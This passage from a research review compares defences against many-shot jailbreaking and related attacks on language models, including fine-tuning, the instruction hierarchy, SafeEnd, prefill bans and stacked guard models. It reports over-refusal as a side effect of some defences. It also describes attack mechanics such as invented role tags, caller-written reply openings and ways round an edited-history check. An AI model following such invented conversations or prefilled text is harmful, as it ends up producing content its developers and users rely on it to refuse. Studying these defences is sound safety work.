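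Supervised fine-tuning on these prompts made the model less likely to respond harmfully to a request with no demonstrations before it. But adding harmful demonstrations still raised this likelihood about as fast as before. The likelihood of harmless responses, which the model now gave without examples, rose more slowly as examples were added. The training therefore taught the model to respond harmlessly but did not stop it from learning harmful responses from the context.

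Reinforcement learning gave the same result. Anil and colleagues trained a smaller version of Claude 2.0 on many-shot prompts of up to 10 demonstrations instead of the usual harmful requests, and the reward model penalised harmful replies. The intercept rose, but the slope and K, the floor that the NLL approaches, changed little. Varying the share of many-shot prompts, up to half of the training mix, made no qualitative difference.

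If the slope is unchanged, a higher intercept only means that the attack needs a longer prompt to reach the same NLL. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that this might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. But combining many-shot jailbreaking with another attack can lower the intercept again.

### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result with Llama-3.1-8B by combining two defences.

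One defence is to remove role tags from the user's text. An attacker can put an invented conversation inside a single user message, using the model's own tags to make it look real. If the service deletes those tags before the model reads the message, the attacker has to use made-up ones. This does not help when an interface lets developers write earlier assistant messages, because those arrive under the real assistant tag.

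The second is fine-tuning, with about 4,000 training examples. Many were many-shot prompts that contained 8 to 49 harmful answers or 8 to 65 insults and ended in a refusal or a polite answer. Half of these prompts used the real role tags and half used made-up ones. The rest of the examples were ordinary conversations and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from the examples in the prompt.

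Ackerman and Panickssery tested the model with up to 48 demonstrations from four datasets. The first harmful dataset and the insults came from the same sources as the training data, while the other two harmful datasets were new. The table shows how much the logarithm of the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token changed each time the number of demonstrations doubled. A negative value means more demonstrations made the harmful answer more likely.

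| Condition | Harmful set 1 | Harmful set 2 | Harmful set 3 | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, made-up tags | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Trained, real tags | −0.011 | +0.010 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Trained, made-up tags | −0.013 | +0.003 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

With real tags, the untrained model's slopes were even steeper on the three harmful sets. Training removed the downward slope on three of the four sets but only reduced it on the first. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the trained model would start giving harmful answers on that set at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which would mean training only delayed the attack there.

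They also had two language models judge the replies to the longest prompts. These are the shares that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate:

| Defence | Harmful set 1 | Harmful set 2 | Harmful set 3 | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 71% | 79% | 4% |
| Role tags removed | 99% | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Both | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

GPT-4 Turbo's judgements were similar, although it approved 46% of the replies to the insult prompts when only the tags were removed. Either defence alone nearly eliminated harmful answers to the harmful requests, but only fine-tuning stopped the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that removing the tags worked partly because Llama-3.1-8B is too weak to interpret unfamiliar ones. A larger model might follow the invented conversation anyway, as Claude 2.0 did when Anil and colleagues changed the tags.

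### The effect on other abilities

A model could resist harmful demonstrations by refusing too much or by ignoring all examples, so Ackerman and Panickssery checked for both. The trained model refused 200 harmless requests that look harmful significantly less often than the original model did, and it refused 200 harmful requests at least as often. To test in-context learning, they gave both models strings of ones and zeros paired with strings of "evens" and "odds", without instructions. The two models did about equally well.

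On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, the trained model scored 7.73 out of 10 and the original 7.85, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest decline was in style. When the judges compared pairs of replies in long harmless conversations, they preferred the original's 52–59% of the time and the trained model's 18–23%. The trained model gave shorter answers with fewer lists. After a long run of refusals, however, the judges tended to prefer the trained model's refusals, which were more specific to the request.

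Ackerman and Panickssery also tried training the model to predict the harmful answers in the invented conversations. This flattened the slopes very well and passed the other checks, but they abandoned it because the model might have learned the harmful behaviour itself. Adding vectors to the model's activations either had too little effect or also disrupted ordinary in-context learning.

### Why the two results disagree

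Ackerman and Panickssery say their model generalised beyond its training set only when the training data included made-up role tags. But their published results do not include a run without these tags, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The range of shots used in training and testing is another possible reason. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30, so most of their test prompts were longer than anything in the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults and tested on up to 48. Their model may have learned to refuse at those lengths while still tending to follow longer patterns.

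The models also differed. Claude 2.0 was a commercial model, and Anil and colleagues found that larger models generally had steeper slopes. The different NLL calculations are a less likely cause, because dividing by the number of tokens lowers the line on a log-log plot without changing its slope.

Researchers could settle the question by training four copies of one model, using up to 10 or up to 50 demonstrations, with or without made-up tags, and then testing all four with several hundred demonstrations. If the NLL stayed flat far beyond the training range, training would have reduced the model's tendency to learn harmful behaviour from context. If the NLL began falling again soon after 50 demonstrations, training would only have increased the number the attack needs. Repeating the test on a larger model would show whether model size matters.

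This test is possible even on the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Ackerman and Panickssery give its context window as 8,192 tokens, but Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it with 128,000 in *LongSafety*. That is enough for about 1,000 demonstrations of the length Ackerman and Panickssery used, well beyond the number at which they predict their defence would start to fail.

### Training on long contexts

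Huang and colleagues also tested whether safety training on long texts protects a model at greater lengths. They trained six open models on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens that combined long documents or conversations with a safe response. Their tests were multiple-choice questions, and the score is the share on which the model chose the safe and relevant answer:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
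|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 43.2% | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 50.6% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 51.4% | 49.8% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 66.5% | 64.8% | 64.6% |

Qwen kept its improvement on texts four times as long as those in training, but Llama lost almost all of its improvement. Huang and colleagues conclude that safety training on short texts cannot replace training on long ones. But when they removed the long context from their own training data, the models still improved about three-fifths as much.

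The study included many-shot prompts, but Huang and colleagues group them with questions about crime fiction and report no separate score. Choosing a safe answer from a list is also much easier than refusing in free text after hundreds of harmful demonstrations.

Training prompts may not need to be as long as the attacks. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues that a model can learn to resist an adversarial string of length *M* added to the end of a request by training only on strings of a length proportional to √*M*. If the same rule applied to demonstrations, with a constant near 1, training on 10 would protect against about 100. Anil and colleagues' results do not support this, since more harmful demonstrations kept raising the likelihood of a harmful answer within 30 shots. The rule may still hold for adversarial strings, which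 work differently from demonstrations.

### Training against changes in activations

Harmful demonstrations move a model's activations toward the region of harmless requests, as Chen and colleagues found. Another approach is to create such shifts during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did this in two alternating steps. Here δ is a change to the activations and θ the model's weights:

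1. Keep θ fixed and find the δ, no larger than a set limit, that makes the harmful answer most likely and the refusal least likely.
2. Keep δ fixed and adjust θ to make the refusal likely and the harmful answer unlikely.

The training also includes ordinary requests without any such change, to preserve the model's other abilities.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method against many-shot prompts combined with an automatically optimised string of text. The attack succeeded 16.5% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B, 3.3% after ordinary refusal training and 0% after the full method, which also trained against changes to the model's input. The full method used nine times as much computation as refusal training and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

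The success rates depend heavily on how researchers score the replies. On the original Llama-2-7B, the same attack succeeded 20.8% of the time according to one automatic grader and 94.9% according to another. Sheshadri and colleagues report a single success rate for each model rather than a curve, so the results do not show whether the slope changed. The size limit on δ may be another weakness, because a long enough prompt might move the activations further than anything in training did.

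### Ranking the sources of text

A many-shot prompt can work only if the model lets a pattern in the context override its rules. Some developers therefore train models to rank text by its source, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to give system instructions the highest priority, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's, and text from tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, if the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN, the model should refuse a user who asks for it.

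The training tasks were simple enough for a short program to check the answers. An attacking model wrote the conflicting instructions, tried several versions against the current model and revised them after each failure. Training raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid human attackers, who could keep refining their attempts, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. When the system prompt included safety rules, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

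Some of the tasks penalised needless refusals. Without these tasks, the model's helpfulness score was 61.3% instead of 77.3%. Even with them, the trained model did somewhat worse on ordinary chat, beating OpenAI's older o1 model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

None of the 16 tests used many-shot prompts. One example in the paper comes close. The system prompt requires replies in JSON, a data format, and an invented conversation shows the assistant agreeing to stop using it. The model kept using JSON. But this was a single demonstration about formatting, not a test with hundreds of harmful answers in the prompt.

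The four-level ranking also leaves out the assistant's own earlier replies, which matter most in a many-shot prompt. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a guide to the prompt format of OpenAI's gpt-oss models ranks them between the user and tools. OpenAI trained these models to follow system, developer and user messages in that order of priority. This training may help explain why harmful demonstrations barely affected GPT-OSS-20B in Dai and Patel's tests, but nobody has compared the model with a version that lacked it.

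Learning one part of the ranking also doesn't guarantee learning the others. *Position, Role or Label?* cites a test of 37 model variants in which strongly favouring system instructions over user instructions did not predict resistance to instructions in tool results. More varied training may help. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) used direct preference optimisation to train two models on pairs of conflicting tasks. In one pair, the system message contains an instruction to wrap the user's text in tags, while the user's text contains an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Both models improved on four public tests with kinds of conflict they had not seen in training.

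### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Developers can also train a model to reason through written safety principles before it replies, a method that *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) calls deliberative alignment. In principle, the model could then recognise a harmful request even when many earlier answers suggest complying. But the paper also cites research in which many poorly aligned reasoning models recognised harmful prompts and kept a strong tendency to refuse through most of their reasoning, then lost much of it just before answering.

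Zaremba and colleagues found low success rates for many-shot attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, but these results do not show how much this kind of training helps, because they did not train the models against the attack or compare them with versions that had not learned the safety rules. They argue that a safe reply requires clear rules, knowledge of those rules, the ability to tell instructions from other text, and the ability to apply the rules to unfamiliar cases. Their results on longer reasoning concern only the last of these.

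An attacker may also be able to shorten a model's reasoning. When Zaremba and colleagues combined 64 demonstrations with text meant to make the models think less, o1-mini was significantly more vulnerable than o1-preview.

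## What protections can be added around a deployed model?

Most companies that build on a language model cannot retrain it, because another company controls the weights. They can still change the text the model receives by giving each item its own context, restating rules late in a conversation or deleting role tags from user text. They can also run a detector, and the provider can limit what callers send.

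Short additions near the end of the prompt have worked best against many-shot jailbreaking. In separate tests, a written warning cut the attack's success rate to 2%, and a single example of a refusal cut it to about 4%. Neither test included attackers who had adapted to the defence. Combining several guard models stops more attacks than using any one alone, but the evidence comes from attacks in a single message.

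### Refusal examples and written warnings

Anil and colleagues tested two prompt changes on Claude 2.0. In one, they placed 20 harmful questions before the attack, each followed by a refusal that Claude 2.0 itself had generated. In the other, they placed a warning paragraph before the attack and a one-sentence reminder after the final request. The warning told the model that the question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that the model was free to refuse.

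With 205 harmful demonstrations, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% with the refusal examples and 2% with the warning. Shorter attacks showed a similar pattern. These figures probably cover all the harm categories, although Anil and colleagues say they are for requests about deception. Their appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories, and the 61% is closer to the four-category average in their main results (59%) than to the rate for deception (73%).

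Position is one likely reason for the difference. The refusals came first, with 205 harmful demonstrations between them and the final request, so recency bias would lead the model to give them little weight. The reminder came just before the model began its reply. The content also differed, since a warning gives the model an explicit rule that it would have to infer from examples, and the harmful demonstrations outnumbered the refusals ten to one. Anil and colleagues did not test the opening paragraph and the reminder separately, so it is unclear which one was responsible for the effect.

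Refusal examples have had a similarly small effect in other studies. When Chen and colleagues added ten examples to Llama-3.1-8B's prompt, the success rate of many-shot attacks fell from 63.5% to 55.0%. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) found that the method stopped 12.1% of otherwise successful single-message attacks on two older models. In all three studies, the examples stopped roughly one in eight otherwise successful attacks. Adding more refusals to match larger attacks might help, but Anil and colleagues consider this impractical.

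They did not measure how the warning affects the model's responses to harmless requests. This matters because a service would attach the warning to every prompt, and nearly all of its users are harmless.

According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, developers can now add a system instruction partway through a conversation. The instruction overrides earlier system instructions that conflict with it and leaves the stored text before it intact, which keeps costs down. A warning added this way would come late in the conversation and have the authority of the system role, but neither Anil and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested one.

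### One refusal at the end of the prompt

SafeEnd, the defence that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, adds one fixed example after the final request. In the example, a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. Every model and every attack gets the same example. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench requests:

| Model | Many-shot attack | With SafeEnd | Gradual escalation | With SafeEnd |
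|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0% |

The protection did not weaken as the number of harmful demonstrations rose from 32 to 256. The attack success rate stayed at about 4% or lower on the two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Two methods that retrain the model on attack conversations did worse, with success rates of 25% and 28% on Llama.

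SafeEnd also had only small side effects. It added about 0.05 seconds to Llama's reply time when the prompt contained 64 demonstrations. Across seven tests of general ability and long-document work, no model's score fell by more than 0.7 points. Llama refused 9.2% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, up from 9.0%. Over-refusal rose most in Qwen, from 1.6% to 3.2% on another set of harmless questions.

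Chen and colleagues did not test attackers who know about SafeEnd, so the low success rates come from attacks designed for undefended models. The example is short, fixed and public, so an attacker could prepare for it. Chen and colleagues list more adaptive attackers as future work.

The rates of exactly zero also need some caution, because a single classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the replies. The last exchange in the prompt is now a refusal of a different question, so a model that responded to that exchange instead of the attacker's request would count as a success for the defence. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed, which suggests that models usually still answer the right question, at least when it is harmless.

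The layout may also cause practical problems. Chen and colleagues write the example as a user message followed by an assistant reply, so a service that copied this exactly would end the conversation with an assistant message, which newer Claude models reject. The service could instead paste the example into the user's message as plain text, but Chen and colleagues do not compare the two layouts.

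### Text that callers write for the assistant

Callers can use the assistant's role tag to invent complete earlier replies, as in many-shot jailbreaking, or to write the beginning of the model's next reply. Developers call the second prefill, and it has ordinary uses, such as making a reply start in a particular format.

Li, Zhen and colleagues measured the risk of prefill in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (January 2026). They took text that went along with a harmful request and put it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the assistant's reply, changing only its place relative to the role tags. Across 32 open models, the text raised the rate of harmful replies by 3 to 5 percentage points in the user's message and by 35 to 41 points in the assistant's reply.

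Their explanation is that refusal training mostly shows models harmful text under the user's tag and seldom shows a reply that has already started badly, so the model treats the opening as its own and continues. Reasoning helped some models recover. On one test set, GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful replies to 35.2% of requests without reasoning and to none when it reasoned first.

Li and colleagues also tested commercial models. These are the rates of harmful replies to AdvBench's harmful requests:

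| Model and interface | Request alone | Caller writes the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, text-completion interface | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat interface | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The two DeepSeek rows are for the same model and show how much the interface matters. Through the text-completion interface, the model gave harmful replies to 40.6% of requests even when the caller wrote no opening. Claude Sonnet 4.5 officially supported prefill at the time and still refused nearly everything, so a model can resist even when prefill is allowed.

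The low rates for the GPT models are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues sent them messages in the layout that Claude uses for prefill, and a service that does not support prefill may treat the prefilled text as a finished earlier reply. Grok's low rate came partly from a separate filter that returned errors. Some rates may also be too high, because a reply counted as harmful if its reasoning did, and the judge sometimes flagged reasoning that only discussed the harm.

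Newer Claude models no longer accept prefill. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for an agent-building toolkit, the restriction also applies on other companies' cloud platforms. In *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. In January 2026, Li and colleagues listed Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral among the other companies offering prefill or a similar text-completion feature.

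Banning prefill does not protect against many-shot jailbreaking, because Anthropic still lets developers write earlier assistant messages. Anthropic now checks the history in one situation, when a developer's program sends Claude's encrypted reasoning back with a new turn. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service returns an error if the system prompt, tools or messages before that reasoning have changed. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since August 31, 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

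Anthropic introduced the check to stop other developers from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, and it offers little protection against a false history. An entirely invented conversation contains no encrypted reasoning, so the check has nothing to verify. A caller who edits a real conversation can choose to have the affected reasoning dropped, and the request then goes through. A stricter rule could accept only replies that the provider's own models wrote, but this would block legitimate uses, such as conversations with Claude in which another company's model takes a turn, which Anthropic allows.

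The check also affects how developers can defend a conversation. If a service adds a warning to the latest message, the warning has to stay in the conversation, because removing it on the next turn changes the history and makes the check fail. Anthropic also tells developers who delete injected text from a history to remove all of Claude's reasoning after the text first appeared, so an agent can lose some of its earlier work when a harmful history is cleaned up.

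### Shortening the history

A service could limit how much text the model reads, which would leave less room for a harmful pattern. Against many-shot jailbreaking, the limit would have to be very low. Anil and colleagues' demonstrations averaged about 340 tokens each, and Claude 2.0 already gave some harmful replies after 32 of them, or about 11,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts a million tokens, so an 11,000-token limit would remove about 99% of its capacity. Anil and colleagues reject length limits because they make models less useful.

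A less drastic option is to continue the conversation but drop or summarise its older parts. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested how this affects ordinary work. Nine models did tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as keeping track of account balances. Each model received one instruction per turn, with either the full history or only the most recent turns and a short summary of the current state.

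Success fell as tasks got longer in both versions, but it fell faster with the shortened history. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history (a log-odds drop of 0.44) and by about 0.50 with the shortened one (a drop of 0.69). At these rates, an agent that succeeds on 90% of 2-step tasks would succeed on about 61% of 32-step tasks with the full history and 36% with the shortened one.

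Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline, and that cutting the history is likely to backfire. Wan and colleagues, however, found that deleting old rounds raised average scores on tasks such as navigating a maze. The results may differ because a model that loses track of one earlier step in Mittal's tasks gets the final answer wrong, while an agent in a maze can often continue from where it is. Mittal also used synthetic tasks, tested no models from 2026, and did not compare the two kinds of history on the one task that involved real tool calls.

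Neither study measured safety. Deleting old turns would remove harmful actions from an agent's history, but it could also remove a refusal or the message that first revealed a user's harmful purpose. Anthropic's compaction can keep the most recent turns word for word, which would preserve a harmful pattern at the end of a conversation, where recency bias makes it strongest.

### Several defences at once

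Luo and Han tested 15 defences, separately and in combination, against attacks that consist of a single message. The defences work at three stages. Input guards screen the request, input modification changes the prompt before the model reads it, and output guards screen the reply. The attacker had between 5 and 80 attempts at each harmful request, depending on the type of attack, and succeeded if any attempt worked. The researchers measured the average reduction in success across five attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5:

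| Defence | Successful attacks removed | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | 12.1% | −1.5% | Not reported |
| Best single defence (WildGuard on the input) | 79.9% | −9.6% | Not reported |
| Two guards on the input | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |
| Two guards on the input, two on the output | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.5 s |
| Two guards on the input, a prompt change, three guards on the output | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.2 s |

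The largest combination let through 2.6% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 20.1% for the best single defence. It did not reduce answer quality any further, but its guard models have 43 billion parameters in total, six times as many as WildGuard. Much of the gain came from using more guards. Three guards on the input alone removed 94.2% of successful attacks.

Adding defences brings smaller gains when they miss the same attacks. If two defences remove shares *r*₁ and *r*₂ of successful attacks and their misses are unrelated, the share that gets through both is

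(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)

The pair of input guards in the fourth row removes 82.3% alone, and the pair of output guards alone removes 83.7%. By the formula, about 2.9% (0.177 × 0.163) should get through both pairs, but 5.4% did. The comparison is rough because the percentages are averages over five attacks, but it suggests that the guards share some weaknesses.

The combinations also worked on newer models. The largest combination stopped every attack that had succeeded on GPT-5.4 mini and 96.3% of those that had succeeded on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also wrongly blocked about 8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, none of which were blocked without it.

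The study included no many-shot prompts or long conversations, which matters for repeated patterns because guard models do much worse on long texts. WildGuard, the best single defence in the study, missed nearly every harmful sample in the longest texts of the *LongGuard* tests. Luo and Han also chose attacks that worked well against undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences.

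### The measures compared

| Measure | What it addresses | Best result | Cost | Tested on repeated patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples before the prompt | Many-shot jailbreaking | Success cut from 61% to 54% | Slightly lower answer quality | Yes |
| Warning before and after the prompt | Many-shot jailbreaking | Success cut from 61% to 2% | Effect on harmless requests unknown | Yes |
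| One refusal at the end (SafeEnd) | Many-shot jailbreaking and gradual escalation | Success cut from 63.5% to 4.2% | About 0.05 s, at most 0.7 points on ability tests | Yes, up to 256 demonstrations |
| Ban on prefill | Replies that the caller begins | No before-and-after test | Developers lose a way to control format | No |
| Check for edited history | Extraction of a model's reasoning | No safety test | Errors or lost reasoning after edits | No |
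| Shortened history | Old patterns in long contexts | No safety test | Long tasks fail more often | No |
| Combined guards and prompt changes | Single-message attacks | 97.4% of successful attacks removed | 2.2 s, 9.2% lower answer quality | No |
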